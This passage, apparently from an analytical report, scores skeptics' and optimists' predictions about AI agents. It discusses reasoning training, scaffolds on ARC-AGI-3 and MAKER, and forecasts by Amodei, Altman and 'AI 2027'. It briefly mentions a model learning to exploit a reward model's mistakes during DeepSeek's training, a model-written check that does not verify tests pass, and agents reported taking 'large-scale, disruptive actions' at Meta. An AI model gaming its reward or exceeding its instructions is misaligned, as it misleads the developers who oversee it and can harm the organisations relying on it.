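Later successes can't change that verdict. Latent Space's writers had early access to GPT-6 Astra and used more than 20 billion tokens on practical tasks. They called it one of a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers". But an enthusiastic launch-day review is weak evidence of reliability, and in any case this one describes September 2026.

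The same sentence written about late 2026 would have **held in part**. The strong reading is no longer true of short, well-defined tasks, because the best agents complete more than 80% of those in OSWorld. It is still true of messier chores, since the best model fails almost 40% of ShellBench's tasks. The weak reading, that no agent completes 99% of ordinary tasks without supervision, holds by a wide margin.

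Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that benchmark scores overstate how useful agents are has also **held**. Two models with nearly equal benchmark results differed by 17 points on Epoch's work, and OpenAI's own staff got less from its models than would be expected from METR's tasks. Their more specific claim, that reliability improves more slowly than accuracy, held for models up to mid-2026 by their own measure. The evidence for it would be more convincing if another group found the same gap with newer models and a measure that counts a consistent failure as a failure.

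Marcus's claim that current agents cannot be trusted with open internet access has **held** by his strict standard, which requires that harmful actions almost never happen. Whether governments should therefore recall the agents is a policy question that no success rate can settle. The factual claim would be disproved if agents from several companies worked for months with real accounts and open access, independent monitors recorded everything they did, and almost none of them exceeded their instructions.

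## What reasoning training fixed and what scaffolds fixed

Most of the successes that count against the skeptics came from a model combined with a scaffold, so a critic's record depends on whether the critic doubted the model alone or the combination. For example, GPT-4 succeeded at Blocksworld when VAL checked its plans. This refutes the claim that an agent built on GPT-4 can't solve such problems, but not Kambhampati's claim about models on their own.

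Knowing where an improvement came from also helps predict the next one. Better training can improve every product built on a model, while a scaffold written for one job may be useless for another.

### How reward can teach a model to correct itself

The clearest evidence about training comes from DeepSeek, which trained a base model only by rewarding correct, properly formatted answers. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers, a simple scaffold technique, raised accuracy to 86.7%.

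For each problem, the training program sampled 16 answers and compared each one's reward with those of the whole group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and four of the 16 are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program then adjusts the weights to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

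The reward doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer. But an attempt that starts badly seldom succeeds unless the model notices the problem and changes course, so most attempts that earn a reward after a bad start contain a correction. Over thousands of problems, the model learns to make corrections more often. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) looks for four such habits in models' reasoning: backtracking, checking intermediate results, setting subgoals and working backward from the goal. In DeepSeek's experiment, the word "wait" suddenly became more common partway through training.

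If the 16 answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs problems that the model sometimes solves and a reliable way to check its answers.

Errands often can't be repeated for practice or checked automatically. A developer can't have an agent book the same real dentist 16 times, and a program that checks a simulated booking still needs a specification of what the user would have wanted. DeepSeek had a similar difficulty with requests that have no single right answer. It trained a second network on 66,000 pairs of answers to judge which was more helpful. It found that training for too long on these judgments could teach the model to exploit the second network's mistakes, so it used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage.

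### Whether better reasoning made better agents

In their running-total test, Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps in one turn, while R1, built from the same base model but with reasoning training, completed more than 100. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the training, because V3 had to answer at once while R1 could write out its working.

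R1 did worse than V3 on a more realistic test. *CORE-Bench Hard*, a Princeton leaderboard, ranks agents on reproducing the results of published scientific papers from their code, which requires installing the right software, running the code and reading the output. The January 2025 version of R1 averaged 6.7% and 4.5% in its two entries, while the March version of V3 scored 17.8% and 8.9%. GPT-4.1, which had no reasoning training, scored 33.3%, while GPT-5 scored at best 26.7%, at medium effort. Each task is worth 2.2 points, so these gaps amount to only a few tasks, but reasoning training clearly did not automatically make a model a good agent.

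Extra reasoning also helps with some parts of an agent's job more than others. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) cites research that found it helps with algorithms, arithmetic, logic and strategy games but does little for looking up simple facts, and sometimes makes the answer worse. In *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 planned better when they thought before each action in simulated physical environments, but became less accurate at navigating and lining things up.

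However, written reasoning may help agents with unfamiliar tasks, where Marcus expects neural networks to fail. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trained agents by reinforcement learning in one simulated setting and tested them in others. Agents that reasoned step by step during training kept more of their ability in the new settings than agents trained to act directly.

### What the harness added on ARC-AGI-3

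ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, runs every model in the same standard harness, which provides no tools. The scores on games it keeps from the public rose quickly in 2026:

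| Model | Score in the standard harness |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The failures of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 looked like failures of reasoning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes models that identified what a button did but could not turn this into a general rule, or that mistook the game for another familiar game. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's jump in score to stronger logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The rising scores are good evidence that the models improved, but they differed in far more than reasoning training.

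OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra gave its score as 99.9%, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A footnote to OpenAI's results confirms that Astra's 99.9% came from OpenAI's harness, whereas Sol ran in the standard one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both the 99.9% and the 62.7% from its own runs. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, still an enormous gain.

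OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that two changes to the harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it wrote to about a sixth. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from its earlier moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and replaced the record with a summary when it grew too long.

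Neither setting gives the model information about the games or checks its moves, and OpenAI uses both in its ordinary products. In the standard harness, Astra therefore had a handicap that its users don't normally face, although ARC Prize argues that a future general intelligence should cope under those conditions. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings open to every customer. The article also says ARC Prize may have tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If so, part of Opus 5's lead over Sol came from the test conditions.

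ARC Prize also varied how much Astra reasoned before acting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW concluded that the scaffolding mattered more than the reasoning setting, which is right for this model on this test. But setting the effort to "none" doesn't undo Astra's training, so the table can't show how a model without that training would do with a good memory. Scores in OpenAI's harness were also already close to the maximum, so the table can't show how much extra reasoning would help in that harness on harder games.

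NVIDIA found an even larger difference when it ran Claude Opus 5 in its own agent system, which adds lasting memory and a supervisor that redirects the agent when it gets stuck. The system scored 100% on the public games, compared with the roughly 30% ARC Prize had reported for the model. NVIDIA warns against attributing the difference to its system, because the settings and the evaluation also differed. The public games also seem easier, since GPT-5.6 Sol in the standard harness scored 13.3% on them and 7.8% on the other games.

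### Old and new models in old and new scaffolds

In December 2025 the Princeton group behind CORE-Bench happened to get results for an older and a newer model in two scaffolds, when a researcher tried the benchmark with Claude Code in place of the group's own scaffold, CORE-Agent. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* gives the scores before the group corrected some grading errors:

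| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Changing only the scaffold or only the model lowered the score, but changing both raised it by 27 points, so the gain can't be split into a percentage for each. The group suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one.

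The result also counts against Marcus's neurosymbolic explanation of Claude Code's success, because the scaffold's conventional logic didn't help Opus 4.1 here. This isn't conclusive, because the benchmark is small and each entry had only one run.

Swapping one good modern scaffold for another may make little difference on average. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) tested each model on 80 private programming tasks, both in its maker's scaffold and in a neutral one. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% in the neutral one. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's and 54.4% in the neutral one. The margins of error were several points either way, so a modest effect is still possible. On repairs to existing software, Opus 4.8 scored 9 points lower in Anthropic's scaffold than in the neutral one, but on contest problems it scored almost 24 points higher. Arjmandi noticed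 this pattern only after seeing the data, and the second figure is based on just 19 tasks.

A scaffold can help a weak model and hinder a stronger one. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) had AI models build scaffolds, then tested those scaffolds with other models. The scaffold that Claude Opus 5.5 built raised MiniMax M3's average score from 0.11 in Claude Code to 0.34, but two other models did worse in it than in Claude Code. With only five tasks, one lucky success could noticeably change a result.

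General scaffolds can now also replace some specialized ones. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026) tested off-the-shelf coding agents on 110 engineering simulations for which other researchers had built a dedicated agent. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 96.4% of them and Qwen3.5-Plus 77.2%, compared with 88.2% for the dedicated agent. The dedicated agent's figure comes from its original paper, so the comparison doesn't hold the model fixed, but it suggests that a strong model can make some task-specific engineering unnecessary.

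### A million steps without an error

The scaffold with the most striking success used a small model without reasoning training. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) describe MAKER, which solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move would have counted as failure. Reasoning models working alone had failed at around eight disks.

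MAKER calls the model, GPT-4.1 mini, separately for each move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, and the scaffold passes both to the next call. Each prompt omits the long history, so old mistakes can't accumulate in the model's context.

Several calls vote on each move, and an answer wins when it is k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p, and all its wrong votes go to the same rival answer, the right answer wins with probability

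P(step) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For s steps, the chance that all are right is P(step)^s. For the 20-disk puzzle this gives:

| Votes ahead (k) | Model right 90% of the time | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 35% |
| 3 | practically 0 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | practically 0 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

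The required margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs few extra votes per step. Meyerson and colleagues used a margin of three. LeCun's formula still applies to MAKER, but voting makes the error rate so small that a million steps are feasible. His conclusion that only a new architecture could keep long outputs from failing therefore did not follow, even if models never improved.

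Voting fails if the model is usually wrong about a step, because more votes then make the wrong answer more likely to win. Voting also needs errors that differ from call to call. A few steps had unusually high error rates for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. MAKER discards answers that are too long or badly formatted, which reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong. Sinha and colleagues combined parallel answers in their adding task but did not get the gains that a larger model brought, so voting is not a general substitute for a better model.

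The task also has to be divisible into small steps. Under the paper's cost formula, using a model that errs on 1% of moves would cost on the order of 20,000 times as much if each call had to produce 1,000 moves instead of one, because two calls would rarely produce the same error-free sequence. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps. They report promising early results on long multiplication with agents that divide the task themselves, but leave open whether important real problems can be split this way.

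MAKER's voting method would work for only part of a task like booking a dental check-up. Several model calls could vote on which practice accepts the insurance, because that is a small question. But the steps can't all be planned in advance, since the chosen slot may vanish and the agent would have to search again. Voting would also fail on the message to the receptionist, because ten calls would write ten different messages and MAKER compares answers by exact match. The MAKER result is therefore strong evidence that scaffolds can overcome compounding error in fixed procedures, but weak evidence about messy work.

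### Whether tools prove the skeptics right

An agent that succeeds by running tests or calling a solver seems to be what some skeptics recommended. Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo relies on outside checkers, and Marcus had long called for neurosymbolic AI. On this reading, the success of tool-using agents confirms that language models needed outside help.

The usual reply is that the model now chooses, writes and runs many of those tools itself. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat, track moving patrols and compare its predictions with what happened in the game. Nobody had given it a planner for that game. When it couldn't run code, it still kept notes in its own compact notation, recording the rules as it worked them out and the sequences of moves it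 planned.

Models are also getting better at writing whole scaffolds. *Doc2Harness* (2026) tests models on building coding-agent scaffolds. Claude Opus 5 scored 47%, up from 28% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Unlike VAL, a checker that a model writes may have the rules wrong. A model that misunderstands a game can write a solver with the same misunderstanding, and their answers will agree. *Singularity-Bench* includes a faulty check in the scaffold that GPT-6.1 Sol built, which stops an agent that has changed files from finishing until it has run a test, but doesn't check whether the test passed.

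The success of tools therefore supports Kambhampati's advice to use outside checkers, but not his claim that models can't find valid plans on their own.

Marcus has a weaker case. Explicit rules and symbols plainly help, as he had said for years. But he also doubted that language models would ever provide the foundation for good agents, and a model that writes the symbols, decides when to use them and fixes them when they fail is doing much of the work he thought it couldn't do. The model still needs an ordinary computer to run the code, but that doesn't show it is incapable of the work, any more than using a spreadsheet shows that an accountant is.

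### Which limits fell to which

The labels below show which change made the difference in the best available comparison. "Training" covers any change to the model, since companies rarely release versions that differ only in reasoning training.

| Limit that agents have overcome | Credit | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding valid plans for new problems, including disguised ones | Training | Newer models did it in one try, without tools or a checker |
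| Catching faults in their own plans | Both | More exact instructions helped older models; rewards for correct answers made checking more common |
| Making more mistakes after seeing earlier ones | Both | Reasoning models did not show the effect; a scaffold can also keep old mistakes out of the prompt |
| Following a known procedure for a million steps | Scaffold | MAKER did it with a small model that had no reasoning training |
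| Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game | Both | Scores rose from under 1% to 62.7% in one harness, then to 99.9% with a better memory |
| Reproducing a paper's results from its code | Both | The large gain appeared only when a new model ran in a new scaffold |
| Using ordinary software through the screen | Both | An elaborate scaffold more than doubled o3's score; later models scored far higher without one |
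| Completing technical tasks that take people days | Unknown | Time horizons measure the model and scaffold together |
| Running a small shop without regular losses | Unknown | Anthropic changed the models, tools and procedures at the same time |

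## How the optimists' predictions about agents scored

People who expected agents to succeed correctly assumed that training and scaffolds would improve together, but that doesn't make their forecasts accurate. A critic who wrongly predicted a limit on what agents could do may still have been closer to the truth than an executive who expected agents to be doing office work by 2025.

### The optimists' case

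Benjamin Todd, who writes about the future of AI, published one version of the optimists' case in March 2025. He argued that larger training runs, reinforcement learning, longer thinking and better scaffolds were driving progress, and he expected all four to keep working through 2028, as he recounts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

Optimists agreed with skeptics that errors compound, but concluded that a modest gain in accuracy per step could suddenly make a useless agent useful. Raising per-step accuracy from 90% to 99%, for example, raises an agent's success rate on a 20-step hotel booking from 12% to 82%.

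In the Council on Foreign Relations transcript *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive based his forecast on earlier predictions that came true. In 2019, when models could barely write a coherent paragraph, Amodei and his colleagues predicted from the trends that within five years models would help write code and earn billions of dollars. He thought the same trends pointed to models that could do any remote work, including tasks that take months, in another two to four years. He was 70% to 80% confident of this and allowed that progress might stop within months.

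The trends of early 2025 mostly measured performance on tasks that a program could grade, so they were a better guide to future progress on those tasks than on errands and office work.

### Altman and Amodei on 2025

The best-known predictions about agents that gave a date were made between January and April 2025. In a January blog post quoted by Windows Central, Altman wrote that agents "may" start to join the workforce that year and make a real difference to what companies produce.

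Altman's prediction is hard to score because he said "may". Ignoring the word holds him to a promise he didn't make, but taking it literally means he can't be wrong whatever happens. It is fairer to score whether the event happened, and to give him less credit or blame than for a firm prediction.

Altman's claim **held in part**. If he meant that agents would take up the general work of employees in 2025, he was wrong, as Newport found at the end of the year. If he meant only that agents would materially change what a few companies produced, he was arguably right about programming. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) estimated that by October AI was writing about half of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into shared projects. Informed people had doubted that agents would get even this far. Marcus, for example, had expected only demos.

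Amodei made a firmer claim that January. Marcus quotes him telling the *Financial Times* that he thought 2025 would be the year AI could do what a PhD student or someone starting out in a profession can do. If he meant doing such a person's work, he was **wrong**, because the best agent of 2025 completed only 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. He may instead have meant answering hard exam questions, but then he was describing something AI could already do, since reasoning models already matched people with PhDs on a difficult science test.

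In a 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said models were "beginning to do PhD and professional stuff" and had gone beyond that in code. He said progress had gone roughly as he expected, give or take a year or two. That margin is reasonable for a view of the whole decade, but a forecast about a single year is still wrong if it misses by that much.

### The share of code written by AI

In the March interview, Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...". He said programmers would still have to decide what to build and how it should fit together.

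Dario Amodei didn't say whose code he meant, but the natural reading is everyone's. After six months, ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* reported that the prediction hadn't come true, though it noted that the share of code written by AI would be hard to measure across industries.

Redwood Research took Amodei to mean code at Anthropic, which it considered a more charitable reading. In *Dario Amodei*, an online discussion of the forecast, one commenter wasn't sure this was charitable, since companies that write routine software might use AI for a larger share of it than a company building something new. But Anthropic's staff have the easiest access to its models and extra reasons to use them.

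The forecast missed on this reading too. Seven months after the interview, a minority of Anthropic's teams had reached 90%, while the whole company was nearer 50%. Counting all throwaway scripts would have brought the figure closer to 90%, but few people mean those when they talk about writing code. Amodei nevertheless told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then narrowed this to "many teams".

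By January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, was saying that AI had written all of his code for more than two months and "pretty much 100%" of the code across Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). If Cherny was right, the company passed 90% between one and five months after Amodei's deadline, but reached "essentially all" within the twelve months Amodei had predicted.

The three-to-six-month forecast of 90% therefore **failed** on both readings. The more ambitious but hedged twelve-month forecast **held in part**, because it came true at Anthropic but nobody has shown anything similar for the world's code. The Anthropic result relies on an informal statement by the head of the product. Redwood Research had already complained about loose figures from Anthropic and asked the company to publish a precise one.

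The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how much work AI does. Low-value code takes almost no effort to write with AI, so people produce more of it, and the share rises faster than useful output. Redwood Research guessed that at a 90% share, Anthropic's engineers would be less than twice as productive.

### The agent milestones in "AI 2027"

Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a month-by-month story about AI development, on April 3, 2025. When he introduced it, Kokotajlo said the team was highly uncertain. The story describes the course of events they considered most likely. Their median dates were later than the story's, because AI could arrive decades after those dates but only a few years before them.

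In the story, companies in mid-2025 advertise agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but they struggle to find users for them. Meanwhile, specialized agents for coding and research begin to change those professions. The agents are impressive in selected examples but "in practice unreliable", and the best ones cost hundreds of dollars a month.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) judged all this broadly accurate, adding that coding agents may have been slightly more reliable than expected. The grade is fair, and these predictions **held**. They weren't very difficult, though, because mid-2025 was only a few months away when they were made and OpenAI was already selling its first computer-use agent, Operator.

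The numerical predictions were less accurate. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would reach 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, up from 72% when the forecast was written. Its authors estimated that overall progress on their quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted.

That figure depends on some debatable choices. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the authors' forecasting model, but at 0.66 times the pace in the graph they had shared, which contained an error. A strict scorer would use the graph, because that is what readers saw.

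In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate of progress from 65% to between 70% and 90% of the pace in the story. It called the chapter for early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate and the chapter about China's response in mid-2026 more of a miss. The estimate rose partly because the new calculation left out old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025.

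One of the optimists' predictions for the end of 2026 looks likely to prove too high. A forecasting model set to the pace of progress in "AI 2027" implied an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by then, meaning that AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person that long. In the newest measurements, by Kinniment and colleagues, the best models have a time horizon of about one working week, and their horizon at an 80% success rate may be much shorter.

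The story's central milestone, an AI that outperforms the best human programmers in early 2027, can't be scored yet. Its authors moved their own dates later during 2025 and then earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 for a similar milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

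### What agents could do and how much people used them

Amodei's January claim was about agents' ability, while Altman's was about their use, since an agent can't change a company's output until the company uses it. Evidence for one claim may have little bearing on the other.

Coding agents spread quickly. By early September 2025, Claude Code was bringing in more than $500 million a year, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. But heavy use doesn't prove that an agent helps much. In METR's randomized trial of tools from early 2025, experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI.

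AI use lagged outside programming. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, though this was more than the 4% most forecasters had expected. Most of them correctly predicted that AI would not have large effects on economic growth or employment.

AI Forecast Ledger links Altman's claim to an August 2026 news report about Meta, which had planned to cut some teams by 60% as part of a reorganization around AI. Meta dropped the plan, and the report mentions agents taking "large-scale, disruptive actions". One company's failure is weak evidence about other companies, but it shows that a company can buy capable agents and still fail to replace employees with them.

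Of the measures of use, forecasters got revenue most wrong. "AI 2027" predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion. However, revenue includes chatbots as well as agents, and customers pay for assistance they check as well as for work they don't need to supervise.

### What a comparison class adds

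A comparison class is a set of other forecasts for the same question. It shows whether a skeptic did better than the optimists, informed people with no side to defend, and a rule that extends the trend. Without one, a critic who expected 20% progress when everyone else expected 10% would look as wrong as one who expected none.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* provides such a class. It analyzes a survey in which 421 people predicted benchmark scores for the end of 2025:

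| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, then 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

A critic who forecast 80% for SWE-bench would have been more accurate than this group, but one who expected OSWorld scores to stay below 50% would have been much less accurate. The respondents were not a neutral sample, since most were early in their careers and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Even they predicted only about half the revenue that AI companies reached.

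Forecasting skill didn't help much either. In a tournament that began in 2022, both superforecasters, who have excellent records on world events, and experts in the field underestimated how well models would do on three tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading. Superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that models went on to reach, while the experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

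### Todd's comparison

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated it. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off and AI experts did better, but company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that readers could have done well by assuming that anything leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

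Todd included his own misses. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. AI reached 94% by September. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by the end of 2027, but now thinks it probably solved one in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for such a result was about 2054.

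The most relevant of his examples for agents is METR's 80% time horizon. Todd writes that most people expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and that AI got there in April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) collected the forecasts between April 20 and May 11. The record was an hour and a half until May 8, when METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This beat the public's median forecast but fell slightly short of the experts' and superforecasters'. Those two groups had not yet been proved wrong, but by the time the survey closed, agents had already made nearly all the progress the groups expected over the next eight months.

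Comparing the forecasts with simple extensions of the trend suggests where they went wrong. The extensions start from an hour and a half on April 20 and assume that the 80% horizon doubles as quickly as METR's main 50% horizon:

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|
| No change | 1.5 hours |
| Public | 3 hours |
| Experts | 3.4 hours |
| Trend since 2019, doubling every seven months | 3.4 hours |
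| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours |
| Todd | 6 hours |
| Trend since 2024, doubling every 109 days | 7.6 hours |

The experts' median forecast matches the older, slower trend almost exactly, so they did no better than simply extrapolating that trend, whether or not that was their method. Todd says that his own early forecasts often fell halfway between the slow trend and the fast one, and that the fast one turned out to be right. On this question, the optimists' simplest assumption, that progress would continue, was more accurate than the experts' caution.

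The comparison is limited evidence about agents because most of its questions concern benchmarks or revenue, and none covers whether an agent can dependably handle an ordinary person's errands, which is what Marcus and Patel doubted. Todd also chose which forecasts to include, and he has a stake in the outcome because he argued publicly in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. He reports some of his own errors, but they mostly support his conclusion because he too had expected too little.

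Todd's finding about company leaders is less precise than his others. His six-to-18-month rule fits Amodei's forecast about code at Anthropic, which came true after seven to eleven months. But Todd devised the rule after seeing the results, and its range is wide enough to fit many outcomes. Under the rule, Altman's forecast for 2025 could come true as late as the end of 2027.

### A matched pair

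Marcus and Altman made predictions about the same thing within days of each other. Marcus expected agents to be "far from reliable" in 2025, while Altman thought they might join the workforce. Setting out what could have happened shows how far the two really disagreed:

| What could have happened in 2025 | Marcus | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Agents did general office work dependably and changed what companies produced | Fell | Held |
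| Coding agents changed some companies' output, but agents were unreliable at most work | Held | Held in part |
| Agents changed nothing of importance | Held | Fell, though he had only said "may" |

The middle row is closest to what happened. Marcus did better than the optimists, but the two predictions didn't contradict each other, since an unreliable agent can still be worth using if a programmer checks its work.

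Marcus was right when the heads of two leading companies were too hopeful, but his success looks less impressive next to people who believed in rapid progress and still expected much the same failures. "AI 2027" also predicted that agents would be unreliable in 2025, though it was written by people who expected extraordinary progress within two years. They had three more months of evidence than Marcus. The 421 forecasters' median prediction for OSWorld was 60%, which meant they expected even the best agent to fail two in five short computer tasks.

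The two sides' predictions will be easier to tell apart in early 2029. Amodei's forecast implies that AI will probably be able to do any remote work by March of that year. Marcus expected agents to do a huge fraction of knowledge work eventually, but "probably not this decade" except in narrow uses. Marcus will be clearly wrong if agents are dependably doing most office jobs by then, and Amodei will be clearly wrong if they still need checking at every step.

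### Whether optimists are early and skeptics say never

Some of the record supports the view that optimists get the date wrong and skeptics mistake a temporary weakness for a permanent one. Amodei's 90% figure was reached later than he predicted, and progress on most measures was slower than "AI 2027" forecast. Kambhampati and LeCun described real weaknesses of the models they studied, but attributed them to a design that later models largely kept.

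The two sides' records differ partly because they made different kinds of claims. A dated forecast is wrong if the date passes without the event, but a claim that something is impossible is proven wrong only when someone does it. The critics who gave dates did not claim that agents would never work. Karpathy expected agents to take a decade, and Patel bet only against reliable computer use by the end of 2026.

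Optimists sometimes underestimated progress. Todd and Cotra both expected it to be slower than it was, and "AI 2027" underestimated revenue. Those who predicted progress too early were mainly company leaders, whose need to sell products and raise money may explain their errors better than optimism does.

The accuracy of a forecast may depend more on the kind of task than on whether the forecaster was an optimist or a skeptic. Most forecasts about mathematics and security contests, where a program can check the answer, underestimated the pace of progress, while forecasts that agents would soon do general professional work overestimated it. SWE-bench is an exception, because progress there was slower than expected even though programs check the answers. Amodei's two forecasts illustrate the difference. His prediction about code came true at Anthropic within months after the deadline, but in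 November 2026 Epoch AI's staff still found no task on which an agent met the standard they expect of an employee.
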